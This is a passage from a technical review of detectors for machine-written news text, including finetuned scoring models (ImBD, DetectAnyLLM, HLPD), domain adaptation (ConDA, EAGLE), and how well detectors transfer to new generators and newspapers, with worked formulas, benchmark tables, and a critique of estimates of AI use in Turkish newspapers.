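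FIBER was fitted on 32,000 labelled texts, a quarter of them from XSum, with machine-written versions by four models including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When fitted and tested on news alone, it had an AUROC of 0.644, against 0.535 for Fast-DetectGPT. FIBER's score is better than guessing (0.5) but still poor.

On an older benchmark of ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts, however, FIBER scored 0.889, below the 0.922 of Fast-DetectGPT alone. This is probably because FIBER had learned how much to rely on Fast-DetectGPT from texts on which Fast-DetectGPT did badly. A variant that re-estimates the two bell curves from the new, unlabelled texts scored 0.911.

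### Training the scoring model

Three recent methods keep the Fast-DetectGPT formula but finetune the model that supplies its probabilities. All three start from GPT-Neo, the 2.7-billion-parameter model that Bao and colleagues used, and train it on pairs, each with a human paragraph and a chatbot's version of that paragraph. As in TuringBench, the pairing keeps a text's subject from revealing whether a human or a chatbot wrote it.

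The finetuned scores are mainly meant to detect human text that a chatbot has revised, which is harder to detect than a fully generated article. In tests of these scores, a reporter's own story counts as machine text if ChatGPT has polished it.

#### ImBD: towards machine style

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate Before Detect*, noticed that chatbots favour words such as "delve", to which an older scoring model gives low probability. Suppose GPT-Neo gives "explore" a probability of 0.9 and "delve" 0.1. In Fast-DetectGPT's units, "delve" is then 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, which is strong evidence that a human wrote the text. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 for "explore" and 0.6 for "delve", then "delve" is 0.8 above the mean and "explore" 1.2 below it, so "delve" is now evidence of machine writing.

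Chen and colleagues make this change with preference optimisation, a technique that AI companies use to train chatbots towards answers people like. For a text *x*, let Δ(*x*) be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability above the original model's. For each pair,

loss = −log *σ*(*β*[Δ(machine version) − Δ(human version)]), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

Before training, both Δs are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the machine version's log-probability by 20 and lowers the human version's by 20, the Δs differ by 40. Multiplying by the paper's *β* of 0.05 gives 2, and since *σ*(2) is 0.88, the loss falls to 0.13.

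The training set consists of 500 paragraphs of about 300 words, all published before 2019 and later polished by GPT-3.5. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights and takes under four minutes on one graphics processor. The tuned model then supplies all the probabilities in the Fast-DetectGPT formula.

On XSum stories that GPT-3.5 had polished, ImBD had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.731 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.954 for GPTZero. The XSum results averaged over six generators are as follows.

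| What the generator did with the news story | Fast-DetectGPT | ImBD |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a new article from its first 30 tokens | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Expanded it | 0.799 | 0.976 |
| Polished it | 0.716 | 0.971 |
| Rewrote it | 0.450 | 0.874 |

(These are averages of the paper's separate results for each generator. Its own summary table swaps the older detectors' figures for expanding and polishing.)

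The comparison within each pair is essential. Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary finetuning, which presumably trained the scoring model to predict the polished texts. The AUROC on GPT-3.5's polished news fell from 0.73 to 0.56, and three times as much data raised it only to 0.59. Learning to predict machine text probably also raises the probability of human text on the same subjects. In the terms of the previous section, ordinary finetuning improves the top of the ratio without taking the bottom into account.

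#### DetectAnyLLM: towards a gap in the score

Fu and colleagues object that ImBD's loss has the wrong target. Preference optimisation implicitly penalises a model for moving far from its original version, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A chatbot needs this penalty so that it still writes well after training, but a detector doesn't, because it never has to generate text.

They drop the penalty and train on the detection score directly. With *d* for the Fast-DetectGPT score,

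loss = |*d*(human version)| + |*γ* − *d*(machine version)|, with *γ* = 100

Training pulls human scores towards 0 and pushes machine scores towards 100, but on the training set the averages ended at 1.9 for human text and 42 for machine text. This explains why *γ* values of 100, 500 and 10,000 gave identical results. As long as a machine text scores below *γ*, its part of the loss is *γ* − *d*, so a larger *γ* doesn't change the gradient.

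Fu and colleagues trained DetectAnyLLM on ImBD's 500 pairs with the same scoring model, so comparing the two isolates the training objective fairly well. On XSum stories polished by GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.629, ImBD 0.949 and DetectAnyLLM 0.988.

They also built a larger benchmark, MIRAGE, with 17 generators and five kinds of text. News makes up 20% of it, but they don't report results for news separately. The table gives AUROCs, with the share of machine-generated texts detected at a 5% false positive rate in brackets.

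| Task in MIRAGE | Fast-DetectGPT | ImBD | DetectAnyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New article | 0.78 (43%) | 0.86 (41%) | 0.95 (78%) |
| Polished | 0.57 (12%) | 0.79 (27%) | 0.93 (78%) |
| Rewritten | 0.55 (10%) | 0.78 (29%) | 0.92 (78%) |

On whole generated articles, ImBD has a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT but detects slightly fewer machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Even the best detector here misses more than a fifth of the machine texts while flagging one human text in 20, which is far too many for a newsroom.

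Finetuning also shifts the scores. When Fu and colleagues retrained ImBD, the average score on the training set was −29 for human text and −12 for machine text, compared with about 0 and 3 under the untuned formula. Any threshold from the original Fast-DetectGPT would be useless, so the tuned detectors need to be recalibrated.

#### HLPD: towards human style

Dai and colleagues train in the opposite direction. Each chatbot has its own habits, they argue, while human writing has features that stay the same whichever chatbot comes next. They therefore raise the probability of the human half of each pair:

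loss = −*β*[Δ(human version) − Δ(machine version)]

A human text now scores high, so the detector reverses the sign of the Fast-DetectGPT score before applying a threshold. In ImBD's loss, the gradient on a pair shrinks as the gap grows, and at a gap of 40 it is only 12% of its maximum. HLPD's loss has no sigmoid *σ*, so its gradient is the same whatever the gap. HLPD also adjusts *β* during training, lowering it when the gaps vary widely between pairs.

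The human paragraphs come from ImBD, but GPT-3.5 either expanded, polished or rewrote each one or generated a new text, with the task chosen at random. The XSum results below come from the three papers, and a dash means the paper reports no comparable figure.

| AUROC on XSum news | Fast-DetectGPT | ImBD | DetectAnyLLM | HLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished by GPT-3.5 | 0.731 | 0.985 | – | 0.992 |
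| Polished by GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.949 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.268 | 0.865 | – | 1.000 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.396 | 0.800 | – | 0.962 |
| New article by OpenAI's o3 | 0.816 | 0.924 | – | 0.978 |
| New article by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.377 | 0.911 | – | 0.985 |
| New article by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.672 | 0.869 | – | 0.945 |
| New article by Grok 3 | 0.665 | 0.987 | – | 0.987 |

The last four rows are the most relevant to news. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 on ChatGPT's articles in 2023, but with the same small scoring models it ranked DeepSeek-R1's articles as more human than the BBC's. The tuned models still worked, although the only machine-written text they were tuned on came from GPT-3.5.

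HLPD's lead over ImBD is harder to interpret because HLPD's training included rewriting and ImBD's apparently did not. ImBD's rewriting scores in this comparison match those in its original paper, which came from a model whose training pairs were all polished texts. On polished news, which both had trained on, the gap is only 0.007 for GPT-3.5 and 0.031 for GPT-4o.

The starting point may matter as well. Fast-DetectGPT's 0.268 on rewritten news becomes 0.732 with the sign reversed, so HLPD starts with a better-than-chance ranking on this task, while ImBD has to reverse the scoring model's initial ranking. When Dai and colleagues trained ImBD with their own loss, its average on texts revised under instructions to sound human rose from 0.81 to 0.86, still below HLPD's 0.94. This suggests that the direction of the score also helps.

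The paper also contains at least one copying error. It gives the same four GPTZero scores for four generators on news and for one generator on four kinds of text. This doesn't affect HLPD's own figures, but an independent replication would be welcome.

### How much news did they train on, and are they still zero-shot?

None of the three tuned scoring models was trained mainly on news. Academic papers make up 57.3% of ImBD's 500 training paragraphs, blogs 14.2%, letters and emails 4.0%, and homework 2.1%. News, literary works and everything else share the remaining 22.4%, so at most 112 paragraphs are news. DetectAnyLLM and HLPD use the same mixture. FIBER's full training set includes 8,000 news texts from XSum.

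The share of news in the training set may not matter much. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports an independent test of ImBD on eight open models. ImBD classified 98.8% of news articles correctly but only 60.0% of scientific abstracts, even though more than half of its training text came from academic papers.

Nobody has yet compared this approach with that of Kumarage and colleagues by training a scoring model and a RoBERTa classifier on the same news pairs. Chen and colleagues report that ImBD scores 0.985 on news polished by GPT-3.5, against 0.639 for RoBERTa. But those RoBERTa models appear to be OpenAI's 2019 detectors, which weren't trained on polished text, so the gap may come from the training data rather than the method.

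Researchers label these detectors differently. Fu and colleagues classify ImBD and their own method as "training-based", while Dai and colleagues list ImBD with likelihood and DetectGPT as "logit-based". Both labels are accurate, since "training-based" describes where the score comes from and "logit-based" describes how it is computed.

Calibrating a threshold on human articles arguably leaves a detector zero-shot, because it needs no machine text and doesn't alter the score. But *AdaDetectGPT*, FIBER and the three tuned scoring models all learn from labelled machine text, so they are supervised detectors that use a zero-shot formula. As with zero-shot detectors, a newsroom can still run them without first collecting articles from the generator it suspects.

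## Does a finetuned detector still work on a new generator or another newspaper?

A finetuned detector often still works on a new generator, especially one related to the generators it was trained on. It can do much worse on a newspaper it wasn't trained on, where it starts flagging human-written articles as AI-generated. The detector in effect learns a likelihood ratio between machine and human text. A new generator changes the distribution of machine text, while a new newspaper changes that of human text. Researchers have tested new generators far more often than new newspapers.

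### From one generator to its relatives

*On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate detector for each of 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and tested each one on the other generators' text. ("Zero-shot" here means that a trained detector is tested on a generator absent from its training data.) For news, each generator was given the first 20 tokens of 5,000 human articles, and all texts were cut to about 120 tokens. The detectors, which were versions of ELECTRA, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, were right about 94% of the time on news from the generator they were trained on.

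To measure transfer from generator *M* to generator *N*, the researchers compared two detectors on *N*'s articles:

gap = accuracy of the detector trained on *N* − accuracy of the detector trained on *M*

A gap near zero means that training on *M* was as good as training on *N* itself.

| Smaller and larger generator | Gap when trained on the smaller, tested on the larger (points) | Gap when trained on the larger, tested on the smaller (points) |
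|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL | −4.4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3, GPT-4 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

Detectors trained on text from the smaller model did well on text from the larger one. Training on the larger model and testing on the smaller one worked slightly less well. Pu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the larger one, plus some others. Each test used about 1,000 texts, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance.

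None of the 13 detectors worked well on all 13 generators. A vote among them averaged 81% accuracy, but only 51% on GPT-4's articles. A detector trained on a mixture of all the generators' articles did better, averaging 88%, and 84.5% on its worst generator. Removing the articles by the larger model of each pair in the table from the mixture hardly changed its average, and its accuracy on GPT-4's articles was still 86%.

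Removing both GPT-3 and GPT-4 from the training data cut accuracy to 52% on GPT-3's articles and 43% on GPT-4's. Half the test articles were written by humans, so at 43% the detector flagged human articles about 15 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. One likely reason is that the other 11 generators weren't trained to follow instructions and picked their tokens with few restrictions, which makes text less predictable. A detector that learned to treat unpredictable wording as a sign of a machine would classify GPT-4's articles as human. Pu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their result shows that a detector trained on many generators can still fail on a company's models if its training data included none of them.

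### Adapting a detector without labels from the new generator

ConDA, the method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed in 2023, is for someone who has labelled articles from an old generator and a pile of unlabelled ones, some human and some by a new generator. Training combines three objectives:

1. The detector, a RoBERTa classifier, learns to tell human from machine on the old generator's labelled articles, using the usual cross-entropy loss. It also trains on copies in which a program has replaced some words with synonyms.
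2. For every article, labelled or not, the detector learns to give the original and its synonym copy similar internal representations, and to keep them apart from other articles in the batch.
3. The detector learns to make its representations of the old generator's collection and the new one's look alike overall.

The second objective is a contrastive loss. For an article *a* with synonym copy *a*′,

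loss = −log( e^(sim(*a*, *a*′)/*t*) / Σ e^(sim(*a*, *k*)/*t*) )

where sim measures how similar two representations are, *t* is a constant and the sum runs over every other text *k* in the batch, including *a*′. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and *a* has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and 0.1 to two other texts. The loss is 0.34. If the copy were no more similar than the others, it would be 1.10. This pushes the detector away from relying on particular words.

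The third objective uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = ‖ average of φ(old collection) − average of φ(new collection) ‖

The function φ maps representations into a space where two collections with different distributions have different averages. Minimising the distance between these averages removes features that only show which generator's collection an article belongs to, while the cross-entropy loss keeps those that separate human-written from machine-generated articles. Without the distance term, ConDA's average AUROC on CTRL's articles fell from 0.94 to 0.78.

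Matching the collections could cause errors that these tests don't measure. TuringBench has roughly equal numbers of human and machine articles for each generator, so the two collections should look alike once generator-specific patterns are removed. But a newspaper's incoming submissions might be 5% machine-written, and forcing them to resemble a collection that is half machine-written could make the detector more likely to label human-written articles as machine-written.

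*EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) needs no articles from the new generator, not even unlabelled ones. It trains on labelled articles from five older generators. It keeps the contrastive loss and adds a second classifier, which predicts which of the five generators' collections an article came from. During training, a "gradient reversal layer" multiplies the gradient of that classifier's loss by a negative number before passing it back to RoBERTa. The second classifier therefore gets better at identifying the collection, while RoBERTa changes to make this harder. The features that remain should be signs of machine writing that the five generators share.

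The table compares both methods with a RoBERTa model finetuned on labelled articles from the generator being tested. FAIR is a 2019 model that Facebook built for a translation contest, and XLM is a multilingual model.

| AUROC on TuringBench news | ConDA, average over five old generators | ConDA, best old generator | EAGLE | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
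| FAIR | 0.812 | 0.966 | 0.896 | 0.999 |
| GPT-2 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3 | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Grover | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| XLM | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.949 | 0.997 |

ConDA's abstract reports performance within 0.8% of full supervision. That figure matches the "best old generator" column, but picking the best old generator requires labelled articles from the new one. Averaged over all old generators, ConDA falls short of full supervision by 0.07. The gap is larger for its yes-or-no verdicts, which have an average F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.93 for full supervision. The unlabelled articles clearly helped, though, since the same RoBERTa trained on the old generator alone had an average F1 of 0.59. In the most extreme case, adaptation raised the F1 of a detector trained on Grover from 0.22 to 0.99 on CTRL's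 articles.

EAGLE needs no such choice, and it scores 0.05 below full supervision. An ordinary classifier trained on a mix of the five generators' articles averaged 0.905. On GPT-2's articles it scored 0.995 and beat EAGLE, perhaps because EAGLE discarded clues that GPT-2 shares with only some of the other generators.

Both methods were much less reliable on the chatbots of the time. ConDA's AUROC on ChatGPT's news articles ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, depending on the old generator, and averaged 0.73. DetectGPT, which used no labels, scored 0.77 on the same articles, and ConDA beat that with only two of the six old generators. Kumarage and colleagues' OpenAI detector, finetuned on labelled ChatGPT articles, scored 0.925 on the collection this test sampled from.

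Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained EAGLE on text from five of the six older generators, then tested it on text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. They repeated this for every possible set of five.

| Share of machine articles caught | Average over the six choices | Standard deviation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 15 points | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 58% | 37 points | 99% |
| Claude | 41% | 30 points | 97% |

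EAGLE's averages were higher than the plain mixture's (75%, 33% and 37%). But the results varied so widely that leaving out one 2019 model could determine whether the detector caught nearly all of GPT-4's articles or very few. The results also don't include false positive rates, so a high figure could partly reflect a detector that flags too many articles, including human-written ones.

### From CNN to the BBC

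Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested the same detectors on both a new generator and another newspaper. They were interested in propaganda on social media, so they studied short, news-like posts. They gave generators the first ten words of CNN articles and cut both the continuations and the originals to 500 characters. Detectors therefore could not use length to tell them apart, which they could have done in TuringBench.

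The researchers finetuned ELECTRA on articles from Phi-2, Gemma and Mistral, three small open models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained one version on Mistral's articles alone and another on a mixture from all three models. They set each detector's threshold on held-out CNN data, aiming to flag at most 5% of human posts, and used the same threshold in the later tests.

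Most of the finetuned detectors did about as well on a new generator as on the one in their training set, including on three chat models left out of training. The hardest of these was Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral. The mixture-trained ELECTRA caught 95% of Zephyr's posts and the Mistral-trained one 93%, compared with 88% for GPTZero, 86% for Fast-DetectGPT and 57% for the OpenAI detector. This is more encouraging than Pu and colleagues' result with GPT-4, but two of the three chat models came from families in the training set, and all three are small open models.

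The researchers then varied Zephyr's text by raising the temperature to 1.2, penalizing repeated words, asking for a tweet, or having a language model paraphrase the result.

| Share of Zephyr's posts caught | Unchanged | High temperature | Repetition penalty | Tweet prompt | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA trained on Mistral | 93% | 77% | 59% | 58% | 71% |
| ELECTRA trained on the mixture | 95% | 88% | 85% | 84% | 94% |
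| OpenAI detector | 57% | 43% | 26% | 24% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86% | 54% | 24% | 42% | 45% |
| GPTZero | 88% | 54% | 89% | 99% | 90% |

Judging by this table alone, the mixture-trained detector is the best of the five. It never dropped below 84%, although its training included none of these changes. Fast-DetectGPT lost more than half its detections when Zephyr was set to avoid repetition.

Then they ran the same detectors on 10,000 human-written BBC articles from XSum. The Mistral-trained ELECTRA had been right about 96% of the CNN posts written by people, and the mixture-trained one about 94%. On the BBC's articles, their accuracy fell to 68% and 60%. Fast-DetectGPT stayed at 95%. Since every article in the test was human, all the errors are false alarms:

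| Share of human articles wrongly flagged | CNN | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA trained on Mistral | 4% | 32% |
| ELECTRA trained on the mixture | 6% | 40% |
| OpenAI detector | 19% | 24% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 5% |
| GPTZero, set to the same 5% target | 7% | 10% |

(At its default setting, GPTZero flagged less than 0.3% of either group.)

The detector that was hardest to fool also produced the most false positives. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its human examples. This may have happened because the training set contained three styles of machine text but only one source of human text, CNN, which made sounding like CNN the most reliable sign of a human author. A detector that uses this rule catches new generators, altered prompts and paraphrases, because none of them sounds like CNN, but it also flags human-written BBC articles as machine-generated.

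The researchers think the two collections differ mostly in American and British English. XSum also removes the opening sentence of each BBC story and uses it as the summary. The training posts all began at the top of a story, so starting one sentence late may have affected the detectors' output.

The test included no machine-written articles in the BBC's style, so it doesn't show whether the detectors could still score BBC reporting lower than machine-written text. If they could, a newspaper could fix much of the problem by using its own archive to set the threshold. Otherwise, a higher threshold would reduce false alarms only by missing most of the machine-written articles.

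#### Why a large benchmark gave a different answer

RAID, a large public benchmark from 2024, includes BBC-style news written by the chat version of Mistral. Results on that news should have resembled the ones here, because Zephyr is also a chat model built on Mistral. But the OpenAI detector and Fast-DetectGPT both had a true positive rate of 0.99 in RAID, while Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues measured 0.57 for the OpenAI detector and 0.86 for Fast-DetectGPT. The 0.57 may even be too high, since the OpenAI detector flagged 19% of human CNN posts in their tests when the target was 5%.

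The two sets of results differed more on paraphrased text. Fast-DetectGPT caught 95% of paraphrased news in RAID but 45% here, although RAID's paraphrasing was meant to be stronger. With the same repetition penalty, scores dropped sharply in both sets of tests, but RAID's were higher (0.50 for the OpenAI detector and 0.40 for Fast-DetectGPT, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 here).

Shorter texts probably explain some of this, because 500 characters is fewer than 100 words. The human articles, prompts and generator also differed. The researchers conclude that a detector's score on a general benchmark can't replace a test on the kinds of text and misuse one expects. Their results support this even for two benchmarks whose texts are both labeled as news.

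### How much of the transfer comes from finetuning?

The detectors so far all start from a pretrained encoder, such as RoBERTa or ELECTRA. Smirnov asked how much of a detector's success on new generators comes from this pretraining.

One test trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of an encoder whose weights stayed fixed. On generators absent from the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for the fully finetuned detector. The probe therefore achieved 76% of the finetuned detector's gain over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

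In another test, Smirnov split the finetuned detector's output into two parts. The first follows the direction given by the difference between the frozen encoder's average representations of machine texts and of human texts. Texts that are more predictable to a language model tend to lie further along this direction. The first part is inherited from the encoder, and finetuning added the second. On new generators, the inherited part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, and the added part only 0.55 to 0.60.

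To check that this direction accounts for the transfer, Smirnov compared only human and machine texts at the same position along it. The AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. On New York Times articles, which were in the detector's training data, it stayed at 0.99. So finetuning teaches a detector a lot about the generators and newspapers it trains on, but most of what it learns doesn't help on others.

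#### What 25 labels can do

The most practical result is that a probe on the frozen encoder needed few labels to outperform a finetuned detector on new generators. Fitted to about 25 machine texts and 25 human ones, the probe had an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.831 for the detector, which was finetuned on about 30,000 samples. With 50 of each, the probe reached 0.929.

Finetuning can still be useful, because the probe had a few labels from the new generators and the finetuned detector had none. Without those labels, the probe scores 0.752, below the finetuned detector. The comparison shows that a few dozen examples from the right generator can help more than thousands from the wrong ones. This agrees with the weak results of ConDA and EAGLE, which tried to detect chatbot text without any labels from the chatbots.

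A newsroom can collect 25 articles from a new chatbot in minutes, but Smirnov warns that a probe on a single encoder is fragile and recommends combining several. The texts from new generators in these tests also came from mixed collections rather than newspapers. The probe was worse than the finetuned detector at separating machine text from formal student essays, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.97.

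#### Is flagging formal writers unavoidable?

Smirnov's boldest claim is a "no-go" result. The direction in the encoder's output that helps a detector recognise new generators measures predictability, and careful, formal human prose is predictable too. No method Smirnov tried, including penalties during training, erasing that direction and combining eight detectors, stopped a detector from flagging formal writers without reducing its ability to catch new generators.

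How often a detector flags human writing depends on which generators it must catch. An ELECTRA detector flagged 5.5% of formal student essays at a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from generators in its training data. To catch 90% of the text from new generators, it needed a much lower threshold, at which it flagged 69% of formal human writing from collections it had not seen and 13% of human writing from the same domain as its training data.

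The 69% applies only when both the generator and the human writing are new, so it doesn't apply to a newspaper that finetunes a detector on its own archive. In one comparison at the same detection rate, the detector flagged 8% of the student essays and 0.8% of New York Times articles. New York Times articles were in the training data, so this is reasonable evidence about how a detector performs on the newspaper it was finetuned on, but poor evidence about unfamiliar newspapers.

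The proof is also narrower than the word "no-go" suggests. Smirnov shows that if the detector's verdict on human text depends only on this one direction, changing the threshold cannot make it treat formal and informal writers equally. Smirnov acknowledges in the appendix that the broader claim, that any training method must sacrifice generalization to remove the bias, is not a theorem and rests on the methods tested.

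In Smirnov's comparison of 56 detectors, none was both fair to formal writers and good on new generators, but this result depended on the chosen cutoffs. One detector, fakespot, had an AUROC of 0.995 on new generators and a fairness score of 0.4955, just under the cutoff of 0.5.

When Smirnov added a few dozen formal human texts to the probe's training set, the excess false alarms disappeared and the probe was no worse at detecting new generators. This held for all three encoders tested. But correcting the detector for one group of writers can raise false alarms for another, so an editor would have to include examples of every kind of writing the newspaper receives.

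Newer generators weaken the argument further. On text from commercial models of 2025, the inherited direction alone could not separate machine writing from New York Times articles. Its AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.50 for the three encoders, so it often ranked the newspaper's articles as more machine-like than the generated text. It never beat the finetuned detector in 27 comparisons. The signal that transferred between older generators therefore doesn't fully transfer to recent ones, and what finetuning adds matters more there than Smirnov's main results imply.

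Removing the direction from a finished detector can help on news. One publicly available detector caught no machine text when limited to flagging 1% of genuine New York Times articles, because it scored many of them as high as AI text. After Smirnov subtracted the direction, it caught 90.4% at the same false positive rate. But on 2025 commercial models, the same correction reduced detection from 81.8% to 74.1%.

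### How finetuned and zero-shot detectors compare on recent benchmarks

*OpenTuringBench* is built from HuffPost headlines, with human originals from 2012 to 2022 and machine versions by seven open models. Most detectors tested had an F1 above 0.9, but this is weak evidence that they work because the benchmark has about seven machine articles for every human one. A program that flags everything would have 87.5% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.93.

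The false positive rate can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The log-probability score caught 98.9% of machine articles with a precision of 97.3%. For every seven machine articles and one human article, it therefore caught 6.92 machine articles and wrongly flagged 6.92 × (1/0.973 − 1) = 0.19 human articles, a false positive rate of 19%. The third column below shows the results of the same calculation for other detectors.

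| Detector on HuffPost news | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Caught at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 99.9% | about 94% | 93% |
| Rank | 98.2% | about 69% | 64% |
| Log-probability | 98.9% | about 19% | 34% |
| OpenAI detector, finetuned | 76.7% | about 3% | 12% |
| DistilBERT, finetuned | 99.9% | about 1% or less | 98% |

The entropy score's F1 of 0.94 is therefore almost meaningless, as is its apparent resistance to a higher temperature. The log-probability score is useful, but it raises far too many false alarms for a newsroom. The test with a new generator, Yi, has equal numbers of human and machine articles, so the log-probability score's precision of 84% again implies a false positive rate of 19%.

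The imbalance probably causes some of these false alarms. The benchmark sets the threshold for the zero-shot scores with a logistic regression trained on the same imbalanced collection. As a result, the regression flags an article as machine-written even when its score is several times as common among human articles as among machine-written ones.

After finetuning, DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, performed well on text similar to its training data. But it detected only 12.7% of human articles that a model had revised and 1.1% of the continuations that models wrote for human articles. The OpenAI detector, finetuned on the same articles, did far worse on text generated at a higher temperature, so finetuning on the same data doesn't guarantee the same robustness. The benchmark also tests detectors on student essays, but it includes no human-written ones, so it can't show whether a detector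 trained on HuffPost would wrongly flag human writing from other sources.

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) avoids both problems, though its texts are answers to questions rather than news. It uses equal numbers of human and machine answers and matches each human answer with a machine answer of similar length. The machine answers are by ChatGPT in one collection, HC3, and by Mistral in the other, ELI5, which takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers trained five encoders on each collection and tested them on both.

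On the collection they trained on, four of the five had an AUROC above 0.99. DeBERTa had 0.991 on HC3 and 0.953 on ELI5. Their results on the other collection were:

| Encoder | HC3 to ELI5: AUROC | HC3 to ELI5: accuracy | ELI5 to HC3: AUROC | ELI5 to HC3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 80% | 0.966 | 90% |
| ELECTRA | 0.960 | 85% | 0.932 | 88% |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 88% | 0.931 | 87% |
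| BERT | 0.949 | 84% | 0.908 | 85% |
| DeBERTa | 0.876 | 57% | 0.889 | 77% |

Simple zero-shot scores based on perplexity reached an AUROC of about 0.91. So most of the finetuned encoders ranked texts from outside the collection they were finetuned on at least as well as these scores did, but their advantage was small.

About 69% of the HC3 question sets come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the human writing in the two collections is largely of the same kind and the main difference is the generator. These results are therefore better evidence about new generators than about new human writers.

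On ELI5, RoBERTa ranked 97.4% of pairs correctly but misclassified one text in five. It gave machine texts an average probability of 0.999 of being machine-written. Its average for human texts was 0.41, up from 0.06 on HC3, and DeBERTa's was 0.85. Almost all the errors were false alarms, and a higher threshold would have removed many of them without missing much machine text.

The same thing may have happened to the CNN-trained detectors on the BBC's articles. If so, resetting the threshold would fix much of the problem, and the 40% false alarm rate would overstate how poorly the detectors transfer.

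## Do the detectors used on newspapers in 2025 and 2026 need training on news?

Mostly, they do not. The largest recent estimates of AI use in newspapers come from ready-made detectors that researchers did not finetune on news. But some of those detectors already had plenty of news in their training data, and at least one study, of Turkish newspapers, used a classifier trained only on labelled news.

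These estimates share a difficulty that benchmarks don't have. Nobody knows how a newspaper really produced each article, so researchers observe only *f*, the share that the detector flags. If π is the true share of machine-written articles, then

*f* = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so π = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 9% of a newspaper's articles, the true share of machine-written articles is about 8.5%. If it flags 1.5%, the true share is about 0.5%, and two thirds of the flags are false alarms. An estimate of 1% or 2% therefore depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate on that kind of news.

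### Classifiers trained on news

In an early study, *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa, to recognise machine-written news and ran it on more than 15 million articles from about 3,000 mainstream and misinformation sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share of articles it flagged rose by more than half on the mainstream sites and to more than five times its earlier level on the misinformation sites.

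Measuring a change is safer than measuring a level. If the error rates stay the same from one month to the next, then

*f*₂ − *f*₁ = (π₂ − π₁) × (TPR − FPR)

and the constant false alarms cancel. The weak point is the assumption that the error rates stay the same, because new generators can lower the TPR.

In *From Perceptions to Evidence*, Ozdemir (2026) applied the same approach to three Turkish news outlets, one pro-government, one pro-opposition and one centrist. The human examples were 1,800 of their articles from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Ozdemir had ChatGPT 5.2 rewrite or revise each article in its newspaper's style, keeping the facts, quotations and approximate length, and then trained a version of BERT pretrained on Turkish text to tell the originals from ChatGPT's versions. Finetuning took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

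Ozdemir then ran the classifier on about 3,600 articles that the same outlets published from 2023 to January 2026, and it flagged 2.5% of them. Using the same outlets for training and measurement avoids the problem that CNN-trained detectors had with the BBC. However, the classifier was trained on human writing only from 2021 and machine writing from only one chatbot.

#### Can the 2.5% be told apart from the classifier's own errors?

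The published test results don't settle this because they are inconsistent. On 360 held-out articles, half of them human-written, Ozdemir reports 97.92% accuracy, 99.38% precision, 98.78% recall and an F1 of 97.08%. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of those last three figures is wrong. The reported precision and recall give an F1 of 99.08%, one digit away from the published figure, which suggests a misprint. But Ozdemir also compares the 97.08% with the validation score and discusses the drop, so the error may not be in the F1.

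Each figure implies a different false positive rate, and so a different share of AI-revised news:

| If this figure is right | Implied FPR | Implied true share when 2.5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy, with errors split evenly | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| F1, with precision equal to recall | 2.9% | none |

Even the most favourable row is based on a test set with only about 180 human articles, so its FPR of 0.6% means one false alarm. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and at that rate false alarms would account for every flag.

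The trend over time doesn't show that the flagged articles were written by AI either. Averaged over the three outlets, the flagged share was 2.9% in 2023, 2.5% in 2024, 2.0% in 2025 and 2.5% in January 2026. A classifier whose flags were all mistakes would produce a similarly flat trend. Steady use of AI would too, but that seems less likely because chatbots spread quickly through newsrooms over the same period.

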